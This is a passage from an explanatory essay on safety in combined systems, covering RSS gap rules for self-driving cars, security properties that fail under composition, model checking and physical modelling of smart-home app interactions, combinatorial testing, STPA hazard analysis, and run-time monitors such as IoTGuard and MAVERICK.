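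The shares need not be equal. If the kitchen fan needs a full unit, the other three can have about 0.61 each. Similarly, the small-gain theorem allows one controller to have a higher gain if the other has a lower one.

### A driving rule that works if everyone follows it

Car makers cannot list every car that theirs will meet, but they can agree on a rule for every car to follow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed such a rule, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

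*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) argues that test driving cannot provide enough evidence that an automated car is safe. Showing that the car causes at most one fatal accident in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A car also cannot guarantee its own safety, because it cannot escape if cars on every side move towards it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore combines duties for each car with assumptions about the others. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes these duties as contracts between road users.

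The best-known part of RSS is the minimum gap between a car and the one ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the front car's shortest stopping distance.

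Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With both cars travelling at 90 km/h, the minimum gap is about 50 metres, or 2 seconds. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 50 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 58 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 78 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 132 m |

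The proof begins with a single braking episode. The front car brakes harder than the rear car (B is larger than b), so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The formula ensures that some space is left at the end.

Induction over time extends this to a whole journey. The rear car sets off with a safe gap. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond by braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, and it must not set off again while the gap is too small. The formula rules out a collision during each response, and the same argument then applies to the next one.

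With many cars, each car works out how hard it must brake for each of the others and obeys the strictest result. Checking pairs is enough for RSS, as long as the duties never conflict, because a collision always involves two particular cars. It was not enough for the fans because they all act on the same pressure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties so that they would not conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

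The RSS proof for multi-lane roads covers lanes that run side by side. Where roads cross or merge, the duties can conflict, so RSS adds right-of-way rules.

An early criticism of RSS, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), was that its rules were not stated in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. Later work has filled part of this gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for cars following one another in a lane, and *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the first formal framework for such proofs at intersections.

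### When the assumptions about cars fail

The main criticisms of RSS concern its assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined those assumptions with support from Intel, which then owned Mobileye.

Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula requires a gap of 17.6 metres. But the cars would collide while both were still braking unless the gap was at least 20.7 metres. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula to cover it.

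A harder problem is that a car cannot measure how hard another car can brake, and may not be able to measure its own braking ability either. Braking depends on tyres, brake wear, slope and ice. Koopman and colleagues calculate that the safe gap at 90 km/h ranges from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice following one with excellent grip. Always leaving 727 metres would be safe but intolerable on a dry summer day.

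One proposal divides driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own safe gap. The proof then holds within each category, but the car may still choose the wrong category. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the safe-gap formula continuously, using the reported grip of the road to calculate how hard the car can brake and adding distance when visibility is poor. The guarantee then depends on the road report being correct and, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, on the car detecting the vehicle ahead.

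Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic because human drivers will not all follow RSS, but still sees a use for the rules in deciding who is liable after a crash, since at least one road user must have broken them. That inference holds only if the rules' physical assumptions were true. In a counterexample from Koopman and colleagues, a car that has left a large gap slides down one side of an icy valley and hits the car ahead, which is sliding backwards down the other side.

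Even if everyone follows RSS, the proof covers only collisions. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to the spacing of aircraft, notes that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow. A line of cars could obey it and still amplify every slowdown.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

A system can lack some kinds of safety even if every part has them. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied this problem in systems that handle both secret and public information. His 1987 paper, *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, used the term "hook-up property" for a kind of security that still holds after secure systems are connected.

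*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example of a security property that every part of a system can have without the whole having it. By this definition, a system is secure if someone who sees only its public messages cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives secret messages and can send its own at any time. At some point it publicly sends "stop", then announces whether the total number of secret messages it had sent and received by then was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent any number of secret messages. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside.

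Now suppose somebody connects the two, so that each one's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B:

| Event | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B a secret message | 1 | 1 |
| B sends A a secret message | 2 | 2 |
| Somebody outside sends A a secret message | 3 | 2 |
| A sends "stop" | Announces "odd" | Announces "even" |

Both systems count every message they exchange, so their announcements always match when no secret messages come from outside. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

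Each system on its own hides its secret inputs among messages that it sends at random. When the two are connected, both count the same random messages, so comparing their announcements cancels those messages out and leaks information about the secret inputs. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that combining several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

The assume-guarantee rule does not prevent this. Abadi and Lamport's version covers only properties that an engineer can check one run of the system at a time, such as whether the pressure ever exceeded 5 Pa. To tell whether a system leaks secrets, the engineer has to consider other possible runs and ask whether different secret inputs could have produced the same public messages.

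McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness, which requires that a secret input never change anything in the system's state that affects its later public behaviour. System B fails this test because a secret message changes its count, and the count determines its announcement. If the message arrives just before "stop", B has no time to send another one to hide the change. B would pass if it chose between "odd" and "even" at random.

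McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive whole. If two situations differ only in their secret information, anything a restrictive system A does in one has a counterpart in the other that looks the same to the public. The messages A sends to a connected system B can therefore differ only in their secret content, which cannot affect B's public behaviour because B is restrictive too. The same reasoning applies to everything B sends back to A.

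Weaker security properties can carry over to the combined system if messages flow in only one direction. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this for non-interference. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) shows that the security condition enforced by several programming tools can fail when two secure programs run side by side. Differential privacy carries over only in part, because each release uses up more of the privacy budget, though by a known amount.

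### Who keeps the list and divides the limit

Contracts require someone to know which devices are present, since the four fans' shares are safe only until a fifth fan is added. RSS doesn't require a list of the cars present, because each car can observe the cars it might hit and all cars follow the same rule.

Someone also has to state a limit for the whole system. For an orphaned water heater with a limit of 2 Pa, the total flow allowed falls from 2.85 to 1.57 units, or 0.39 for each of four fans. On the European grid, ENTSO-E provided such a limit when it calculated how much generation could safely keep the old 50.2 Hz threshold.

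Finally, somebody needs the authority to divide the limit, because every device owner would prefer a larger share. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in their formula for this reason. A higher value for the front car's braking makes the rule safer but leaves room for fewer cars on the road, and the right balance can't be determined by mathematics alone. In the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the manager played a similar role by writing safety requirements before dividing the work. However, an agent's guarantee is much harder to state and test than a fan's maximum flow.

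Most homes have nobody in this position. A shared controller could fill that role and waste less of the limit than fixed shares, which reserve air for fans that are off. If two fans were running at a full unit each, it could allow a third fan 0.85 units. But it would have to check the remaining allowance and assign it in a single step, as with a privacy budget.

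## Finding harmful combinations before use

Contracts require somebody to list the devices and divide the limits. If nobody does, engineers can still search for harmful combinations before people rely on the devices, but there are a great many. Fifty devices, each either on or off, form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) joint states. An inspector who tested one combination a minute, day and night, would need about 20 hours for the pairs, two weeks for the groups of three and two billion years for all the joint states.

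Each additional on-off device doubles the number of joint states, a growth engineers call state explosion. Devices with more than two states increase the number faster. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 readings have 4,500 joint states.

Testing only pairs of devices could miss the danger from the three extractor fans, which exceed the 5 Pa limit only when all three run. A single test with all three running reveals it, because adding an extractor never reduces the pressure drop. This works whenever every device pushes a quantity in the same direction. It fails if the house also has a fan that blows fresh air in, because a test with everything on doesn't show what happens when that fan is off. Devices that trigger one another may have no single worst case.

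### Searching every state

Model checking is the most thorough method. An engineer supplies a model of the devices and their rules, and an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. A program called a model checker takes the starting state and works out every state that a single event could produce, then every state that could follow those, and so on. If a state breaks the invariant, the program prints the events that led there. If it runs out of new states first, the model is safe, though the real devices may differ from the model.

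*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) gives an example with two SmartThings apps. One opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers when there is smoke and heat. The other closes the valve when a moisture sensor gets wet, to limit the damage from a leak. The paper's model checker, also called Soteria, found that together the apps violate the invariant that the sprinklers work during a fire. Water from the sprinklers wets the sensor, so the second app closes the valve while the fire is still burning.

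Soteria builds its model from the apps' code and limits the number of states by merging settings that an app treats alike. For example, if an app sets the thermostat only to 68°F, the model has two thermostat states, 68°F and any other temperature, instead of 45.

Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps, including 35 official apps that had passed SmartThings' own review. Nine apps, none of them official, broke a rule on their own. They then examined 28 groups of apps that a household might install together. Three groups, containing 17 apps in total, produced 11 further violations. Ten of those 17 apps were official and had broken no rule on their own. In one group, some apps changed the home's mode when motion stopped, and others responded to the new mode by turning off a security system, a smoke detector and a heater.

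Some violations are behavior that users want. The researchers asked SmartThings users about the apps that had failed when checked on their own. One of these apps sounded a flood alarm when there was no water, and a user replied that he relied on that alarm to know when his Christmas tree needed watering.

*IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) checked 150 apps against 45 rules and found 147 violations. It attributes 12 to failed devices or lost messages and 135 to interactions between apps. In one violation, two apps turned off the lights, a third then switched the home to night mode, and a fourth responded to the mode change by unlocking the main door.

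The count of 135 violations overstates how often safe apps combine to cause harm. At least one violation involved a single app, which turned off a heater on a cold night. Another 22 were repeated commands, such as turning on a light twice. Seven student volunteers chose the settings that produced 97 of the 135. Five of them misread the instructions for one thermostat app and connected both a heater and an air conditioner to it, so the app turned on both at once.

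Chi and colleagues used less computation by comparing rules two at a time. Their program first checks whether one rule's action can trigger the other, then whether both rules' conditions can be true together. It can build long chains by joining linked pairs. The program finds no links between fans, because fans do not trigger one another.

### How quickly the search grows

Nguyen and colleagues timed their program on a laptop as it checked a home with five related apps and ten devices. The time depended on how many outside events, such as somebody opening a door, could occur in a row.

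| Events in a row | Time to check |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7 seconds |
| 7 | 51 seconds |
| 8 | 6.6 minutes |
| 9 | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 5.9 hours |
| 11 | 23.4 hours |

Each additional event, up to ten, multiplied the checking time by seven to eight. A family coming home could cause eleven events in a few minutes, so even a day of computing covers only a short period of real use. The program also skips some states to save memory, so a check that finds no problems is strong evidence but not proof.

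Nguyen and colleagues kept the times this low by assuming that all the effects of one event finish before the next event begins. A check of two apps and seven devices with four events in a row took a second with this assumption, but was still running after a week without it. The assumption hid no violations in the small systems where they tested it, but it excludes the kind of overlap that caused the AWS outage. *TAPInspector* (2021) drops the assumption. It models rules that run at the same time, rules that take a while to act, and slow physical channels such as heat, and it defines nine new kinds of harmful interaction that can arise under these conditions.

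Some model checkers can handle a huge number of states because they work with formulas that each describe many states at once. The formula "fan 1 is on", for instance, describes half of the 10¹⁵ states of a home with 50 devices. Celik and colleagues cite earlier work that verified models with more than 10²⁰ states in this way. The approach works well as long as the formulas stay short, which depends on how the devices affect one another.

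The two 2018 programs are now mainly of historical interest because SmartThings has retired the app platform they were built for, and neither calculates how devices change a room. IotSan's model, for example, lets sensor readings change in any order rather than simulating how a heater warms the room, so it covers many real situations but also some impossible ones. Later programs added delays and physical effects. More recent tools, such as the language model with a knowledge graph that Marghalani and colleagues tested, also use a record of what each device affects.

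### Modelling heat, sound and motion

*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2022) describes IoTSeer, a program that uses physics to calculate the combined effects of several devices. It starts with general equations for how heat, sound, light and other effects spread from a device to a sensor. The researchers then turn on each device by itself for about 30 minutes and record the sensor readings to measure how strong its effects are in a particular house.

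These tests still examine one device at a time, but they are useful because the program accounts for how the effects combine. Similarly, an engineer can measure one fan and use the leakage formula to predict the drop for three.

Different effects combine differently. Temperature changes add up, but sound levels in decibels (dB) combine as

L = 10·log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …)

Suppose three machines each produce 60 dB at a sensor that reacts at 64 dB. Any two together produce 63.0 dB, which is too quiet, and all three produce 64.8 dB, which sets it off. IoTSeer found a similar case in a real house, where an air conditioner, a washing machine and a dryer were loud enough together to trigger a sound sensor. The sensor then set off three apps, one of which phoned the resident.

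### Why nobody can write a perfect checker

A model checker cannot list all the states of such a house, because a temperature can take infinitely many values and a heater can start at any instant. Ozmen and colleagues point out that full verification of their model is undecidable, meaning no program can give the correct answer in every case.

No method can always determine whether a system of switches and continuous quantities can reach a harmful state, because such a system can imitate a computer. For example, a temperature can store the whole number n as 1/2ⁿ of a degree, so that halving the temperature adds one to the number and doubling it subtracts one. A checker that always worked could therefore also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Having infinitely many states would not by itself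 rule out such a checker.

The limit applies to methods that must work for every system. Engineers can still prove that a particular house is safe, as they do for the fans by using contracts.

IoTSeer uses falsification, which means searching for a run that breaks a rule. The program measures how close each simulated run comes to breaking the rule. If the rule is that the pressure drop must stay below 5 Pa, a run that peaks at 4.2 Pa has a margin of 0.8, and a run that peaks at 5.4 Pa has a margin of −0.4. The search repeats these steps:

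1. Choose a starting time for each device.
2. Simulate the run and calculate the margin.
3. Change the starting times in a way that is likely to reduce the margin.

The search stops when the margin becomes negative or after a set number of attempts, which was 100 in this study. If it finds no harmful run, the house may be safe or the search may have missed one.

### Sixteen violations in one house

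Ozmen and colleagues tested IoTSeer in a real house with 14 devices, six sensors and 39 apps. The measurements took seven hours. The program found 16 violations, and the researchers reproduced them all in the house.

| What happened | Violations |
|---|---|
| The robot vacuum's motion set off five apps, including one that unlocked a door | 5 |
| The waste disposal unit's noise set off three apps | 3 |
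| The television's sound set off two apps | 2 |
| The air conditioner, washing machine and dryer together set off three apps | 3 |
| The light from a bulb and the television together turned off the lights | 1 |
| The air conditioner cooled the house at night, which turned on a light | 1 |
| The vacuum set off the heater while nobody was home, and the warmth turned on a light | 1 |

The researchers compared IoTSeer with three earlier programs and concluded that the best would have found only 2 of the 16. One of the three would also have raised 18 false alarms. The comparison seems to rest partly on reasoning about how the earlier programs work, since it assumes that two of them identify every physical effect correctly.

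Much of the difference comes from rules that the earlier programs lacked. Fourteen of the 16 violations break rules that Ozmen and colleagues wrote about what residents intend, such as that a vacuum cleaner must not set off an app meant to detect people. The other two, which the earlier programs would also have found, break more ordinary rules about what may happen at night or while nobody is home. Better modeling of physics was still essential for finding the four violations in which several devices acted together, because no single device was strong enough to cause them. Most of the 16 would be more annoying than dangerous. The unlocked door is the clearest exception.

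A simpler search, which tried starting times at ten-minute intervals over an hour, found the same 16 violations as falsification. It was slower because it ran every combination of seven starting times per device, which meant 343 runs for three devices and 117,649 for six. Falsification took hardly any longer as devices were added.

The results apply only to the house as it was when it was tested. When the researchers moved two sensors and the television, three of the earlier effects disappeared and two new ones appeared. IoTSeer can recalculate the effects after a move, using radio signals to estimate the new distances. These estimates were off by 22.8% on average, and an error of more than 20% would have made the program miss the washing machine's effect on the sound sensor.

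### Testing a few settings at a time

Model checking and falsification both need a model. Combinatorial testing needs only the real system and somebody, or some program, to judge the result of each test. It relies on the fact that one test of 50 devices tries a setting for all 1,225 pairs at once, so a small number of well-chosen tests can cover every setting of every pair. Four tests are enough for three fans:

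| Test | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 0 Pa |
| 2 | On | On | Off | 2.9 Pa |
| 3 | On | Off | On | 2.9 Pa |
| 4 | Off | On | On | 2.9 Pa |

For each pair of fans, the four tests include both on, both off, and each one on without the other. All four pass, so they miss the danger. Another set of four tests runs all three fans together and then each one alone. It covers the pairs equally well and reveals the danger. An engineer who covers only pairs therefore needs luck to find harm that requires three devices.

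Covering larger groups costs less than one might expect. A random test gives three particular devices a particular setting, such as on, on and off, one time in eight. Fifty devices have 19,600 × 8 = 156,800 such settings. After N random tests, the expected number still untried is

156,800 × (7/8)^N

This falls below 1 at N = 90. An average below 1 means that at least one set of 90 tests leaves nothing untried. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

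| Groups covered, out of 50 devices | Settings to try | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two devices | 4,900 | 9 |
| Three devices | 156,800 | 90 |
| Four devices | 3.7 million | 235 |
| Six devices | 1.0 billion | 1,317 |

The figure of nine for pairs is exact and comes from a theorem, while the other numbers are upper limits that a good program can lower.

The number of factors that need to be tested together depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the standards institute NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single setting triggered 67% of the failures in one NASA application. Settings of at most two factors accounted for 93%, and of at most three for 98%. Failures in other software involved more factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) traced about 40% of a web server's failures to one value and another 30%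 to two, so almost a third involved three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors, and in several studies, tests covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*, this took between 1/20 and 1/700 as many tests. NIST acknowledges that the method may not find every defect.

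The rule also rests on narrower evidence than its wording suggests. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies, covering medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. In the last study, the researchers planted the errors themselves. Failures that need seven factors would also be rare in use and hard to diagnose, so their absence from the records is weaker evidence than it seems.

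A more serious problem is that the studies concern settings inside a program, while harm from devices that act on a shared quantity can require far larger groups. For example, ENTSO-E's safe limit of 4,500 MW switching off at 50.2 Hz corresponds to roughly 150,000 average-sized German solar systems, so testing six inverters, or even six hundred, would not have revealed the danger.

Test sets that cover combinations of settings don't cover the order of events, so the 2010 guide also includes a second kind that does. If it covers groups of three, each of the six possible orders of any three events occurs in at least one test.

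### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which accounts for accidents in which no component has failed, as she explains in the *STPA Handbook*. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. Finally, they ask how each command could be unsafe and why a person or system would give it in circumstances that make it unsafe.

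*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the app that closes the water valve.

| How the command can be unsafe | Closing the water valve |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A pipe leaks and floods the basement |
| Something gives it in the wrong situation | The sprinklers lose their water during a fire |
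| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The valve closes after the leak has done its damage |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The valve stays closed after the repair, so the sprinklers are dry in the next fire |

The analysts then look for reasons the app might close the valve during a fire. One possible cause is that the moisture sensor cannot distinguish sprinkler water from a leak, and the app receives no information from the smoke detector. The analysts could require the valve to stay open while the smoke detector is sounding. That requirement needs its own analysis, because smoke from burnt toast during a real leak would then keep the water running. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as a process that analysts repeat whenever they change the controls.

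Older methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), start from failures. FMEA lists how each part could fail and what would follow. For the sprinklers, the list would include a stuck valve, a dead sensor and a lost radio message. It would probably not include the accident that Soteria found, because the valve, the sensor and both apps all work. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) chose STPA for a similar reason, noting that traditional methods were designed for isolated component failures. FMEA is still useful for failures like the stuck valve, and unlike STPA, it can include estimates of how often each part fails.

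Ordinary STPA examines one command at a time, so analysts must think to include other devices when they describe the situation. They would catch the problem with the three fans only if someone wrote down "while two other fans are running". *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, extends the method to combinations of commands from several controllers. The extended method looks for gaps, overlaps, handovers and mismatches in authority. The sepsis task would be an example of a gap, since every AI coder could finish its part without anyone testing the whole program. An algorithm groups similar combinations to keep their number manageable.

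Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of accidents that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis often finds something new whatever the method. It would be fairer to compare two separate teams that start at the same time and use different methods.

The diagram is also harder to draw when nobody wrote the controller's rule. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn their behaviour by trial and error. Analysts cannot look up such a controller's rule in a design document, so they have to study what it does.

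### Language models as analysts and residents

STPA takes a lot of expert time, and several groups now use language models to draft parts of it. A model can quickly suggest situations in which a command would be unsafe, including some that a tired analyst might skip. These drafts are especially useful when the analysis must be repeated after every design change.

The drafts need checking, and automatic checks are still weak. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. The paper's own checks rely partly on searching for particular wording, so a paraphrase can get past them. Companies can also change the models they host without notice, so the same request may produce a different analysis a month later. The study covers only two AI tools, and its results may not extend to other methods such as FMEA.

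Language models are more dependable when a program can test their suggestions. *REINS* runs the software in each order that its AI agent proposes, so a wrong guess wastes one run. Entries in a hazard analysis have no such test, so a wrong one may stay until an expert notices it.

Researchers have also used language models to imitate residents, as in *From Ideal to Real*. Its simulated home was a single room with seven devices and ten safety rules, and the simulation used real weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 minutes, a language model received the time, temperature, humidity and state of the devices, and chose which ones to turn on or off. A program checked for rule violations once a minute.

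Without residents, the room broke four of the ten rules at some point. With a language model in control, it broke every rule more often. The room without residents broke rules more often in cold weather, while the simulated residents caused the most trouble in the hot months and in January. A home that passes its tests in June may therefore fail them in winter.

It is less clear whether these results show how people behave. The researchers attribute the violations to the unpredictability of human decisions, which they say the models learned from human writing. But they used small models from 2023, never compared them with real residents, and gave them a faulty example to learn from. In that example, the room is at 0°C, but the answer leaves the air conditioner off because the temperature is supposedly already 16°C. Some violations may be the models' mistakes. Others may be ordinary choices,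 since a resident who turns off the heater on a cold day breaks one of the rules even if no devices interact harmfully. Newer models would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but only a comparison with real households could show whether they behave like residents.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they catch, so a clean result from one says little about the harm that another looks for.

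| Method | What it catches well | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Chains, contradictory commands and harmful orders | Computing time, which grows steeply | Anything missing from the model, such as heat or a shared plug |
| Physical modelling with falsification | Effects that combine through heat, sound or light | About 30 minutes of measurement per device | Runs that the search never tries, and devices that somebody has moved |
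| Combinatorial testing | Harm that needs only a few settings at once | Running the tests and judging each result | Harm that needs many devices, and order unless the tests cover it |
| STPA | Commands that are wrong for the situation, and missing information | Expert time | Situations nobody thinks of, and exact amounts |
| Language models as residents | Unexpected human actions | A simulated home | Differences between the model and real people |

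An engineer can use the methods together. For the fans, STPA might suggest that starting an extractor is unsafe while others are running, but not how many are too many. A physical model gives that number, and one test with all the fans on confirms it. If every link in a chain of apps runs through software, a physical model adds little and a model checker is the better choice.

All of these methods require someone to decide beforehand what counts as harm. Most of IotSan's rules about the physical state of a home concern temperature, locks, alarms and water. A program that searched all 10¹⁵ states of a house would still fail to flag the three fans if nobody had set a limit on air pressure.

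## Monitoring and correcting devices in use

A check before use covers only the devices a home has at that time, in their current places and with their current software. People then buy new devices, move old ones and write new rules, and manufacturers send out updates. If a home has 50 devices and each receives four updates a year, one of them changes about every two days. IoTSeer needed seven hours of measurements for one house, and nobody will repeat those every two days.

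A run-time monitor is a program that checks the joint state of the devices while people use them and intervenes when an action would break an invariant. It avoids the enormous search because it checks only the current state and the next action. With 50 on-off devices, for example, there are only 50 ways to switch a single device at any moment. In the extractor fan example, a monitor that has the leakage formula and the 5 Pa limit would let the first two fans start and block the third.

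### Blocking an action before it happens

Celik, Tan and McDaniel (2019), in *IoTGuard*, describe an early monitor for SmartThings apps and IFTTT rules. It works in three steps:

1. Before a resident installs an app, a program adds some lines to the app's code. The app then reports each event it receives and each action it is about to take.
2. A server in the home joins these reports into a graph. When one app's action is the event that another app waits for, the graph links the two.
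3. The server compares the graph with 36 rules, such as that the door must be locked when nobody is home, and tells the app whether it may act.

In one of the paper's examples, a rule switches the lights on and off at night to deter burglars by making an empty house look occupied. A second app takes the light as a sign that somebody has come home and changes the home's mode. A third app responds to the new mode by turning on the heater and a slow cooker and unlocking the patio door, which leaves the empty house open to burglars. IoTGuard blocks the third app's harmful actions but lets the lights keep switching on and off.

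Celik and colleagues first tried their monitor, IoTGuard, on 20 apps they had written with flaws, and it stopped all 12 violations. They then ran 35 official SmartThings apps and 30 published IFTTT rules in a simulated home with 29 devices. No official app caused a violation entirely on its own. When the apps shared devices, IoTGuard blocked 18 actions according to the paper's text, or 16 according to its abstract. Several only repeated a command, such as turning on a light that was already on. Others were more serious, such as turning off an alarm when the home changed mode.

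The check added about 0.09 seconds to an app's usual half-second response time, and 0.12 seconds when ten apps interacted. A resident would hardly notice the delay, since many devices take more than a second to carry out a command.

### Which device caused the reading?

A single reading sent to a monitor can have several causes. When a leak sensor reports a leak, the cause may be a burst pipe, a spilt watering can, a working fire sprinkler or a fault in the sensor. One of IoTGuard's rules requires the water valve to close whenever the sensor reports a leak. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that run a home, points out that this is the wrong response to a spill or a faulty sensor. It also cites a test in which language models had to label logs from household devices as normal or abnormal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, labelled 78% of the normal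 logs as abnormal.

The sprinkler accident that Soteria found is harder still, because two sensible rules give the water valve opposite commands. IoTGuard relies on the resident to specify in advance which command takes priority. If the resident hasn't done so, it follows the first matching rule or prompts the resident to choose when the conflict occurs.

Mazhar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERICK*, tried to rebuild IoTGuard, whose full code is not public, and concluded that it could not protect the sprinklers even with the right rule. Its graph links apps through software, whereas the sprinkler affects the leak sensor through water. This criticism may go slightly too far, because IoTGuard also has a general rule against two apps sending one device opposite commands, which should catch the clash without any knowledge of the water. But the resident still has to have chosen the right command.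 Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021) addressed the missing physical link more directly with IoTSafe, a monitor that accounts for physical interactions between devices.

IoTGuard's record of device states can also become outdated. IoTGuard records a change only when an app responds to it, so if a resident closes the water valve by hand and no app responds, the record still shows the valve as open. IoTGuard then allows or blocks later actions based on the outdated state.

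MAVERICK, the monitor that Mazhar and colleagues built, sits between the devices and every service that controls them, so all commands and status messages pass through it. It can therefore block commands from IFTTT, even though outsiders cannot add code to IFTTT's rules. Because of this restriction, Celik and colleagues had to rewrite the rules as SmartThings apps to test them. MAVERICK does not support devices that communicate with their maker's service over an encrypted internet connection.

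### When stepping in does harm

Blocking an action leaves a device in its current state, which may be more harmful than the action. Celik and colleagues give the example of a resident who goes on holiday and arranges for a security firm to enter the house at a set time. A rule that keeps the door locked while the resident is away shuts the firm out. In a fire, the same rule could stop an app from unlocking the door for a guest whom the system has not registered as present. IoTGuard has another rule that the door must not be locked when there is smoke, so here too somebody must decide which rule takes priority. Asking the resident during the fire is little help if the resident is asleep.

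Even an accurate monitor blocks many harmless actions when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Those 999 mistaken blocks are tolerable if each one only leaves a lamp off.

The right threshold therefore depends on the device. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when

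p·H > (1 − p)·B, or p > B / (B + H)

For a heater in an empty house, wrongly allowing an action might do 99 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it, so the monitor should block the action once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. For an exit door, wrongly blocking an unlock command could do as much harm as wrongly allowing it, or far more, so the monitor should block the command only when danger is likely.

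MAVERICK can also correct a harmful state that it could not prevent. Each of its rules pairs an invariant with actions to take if something breaks it. For the invariant "if everyone is away, the front door is locked", the monitor drops any command to unlock the door. If somebody unlocks the door by hand and the lock reports this, the monitor sends a command to lock it.

Corrections can themselves be dangerous. Mazhar and colleagues describe a resident who shuts the water valve for maintenance and forgets to reopen it, which leaves the sprinklers dry. A monitor that reopened the valve would fix this, but it would flood the kitchen if the pipe were still in pieces. MAVERICK does not check its corrections against the other rules as it sends them. A separate program checks them beforehand, but it assumes that only one rule is broken at a time and shows only that some sequence of events leads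 back to safety. Mazhar and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in every case whether a home can return to a safe state, using the same kind of argument that rules out a perfect checker.

### Dividing the blame among robots

A monitor that blocks the same combination every day has not fixed anything. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, instead change the robots' plans so that the harm stops arising. Their method is for robots that do little or no harm alone but do harm together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor for people when several carry large shelves through it. It has four steps:

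1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor works out the penalty for the harm that the plans cause together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty among the robots according to what each could have changed.
4. Each robot plans again. Its own task still comes first, and reducing its share of the penalty comes second.

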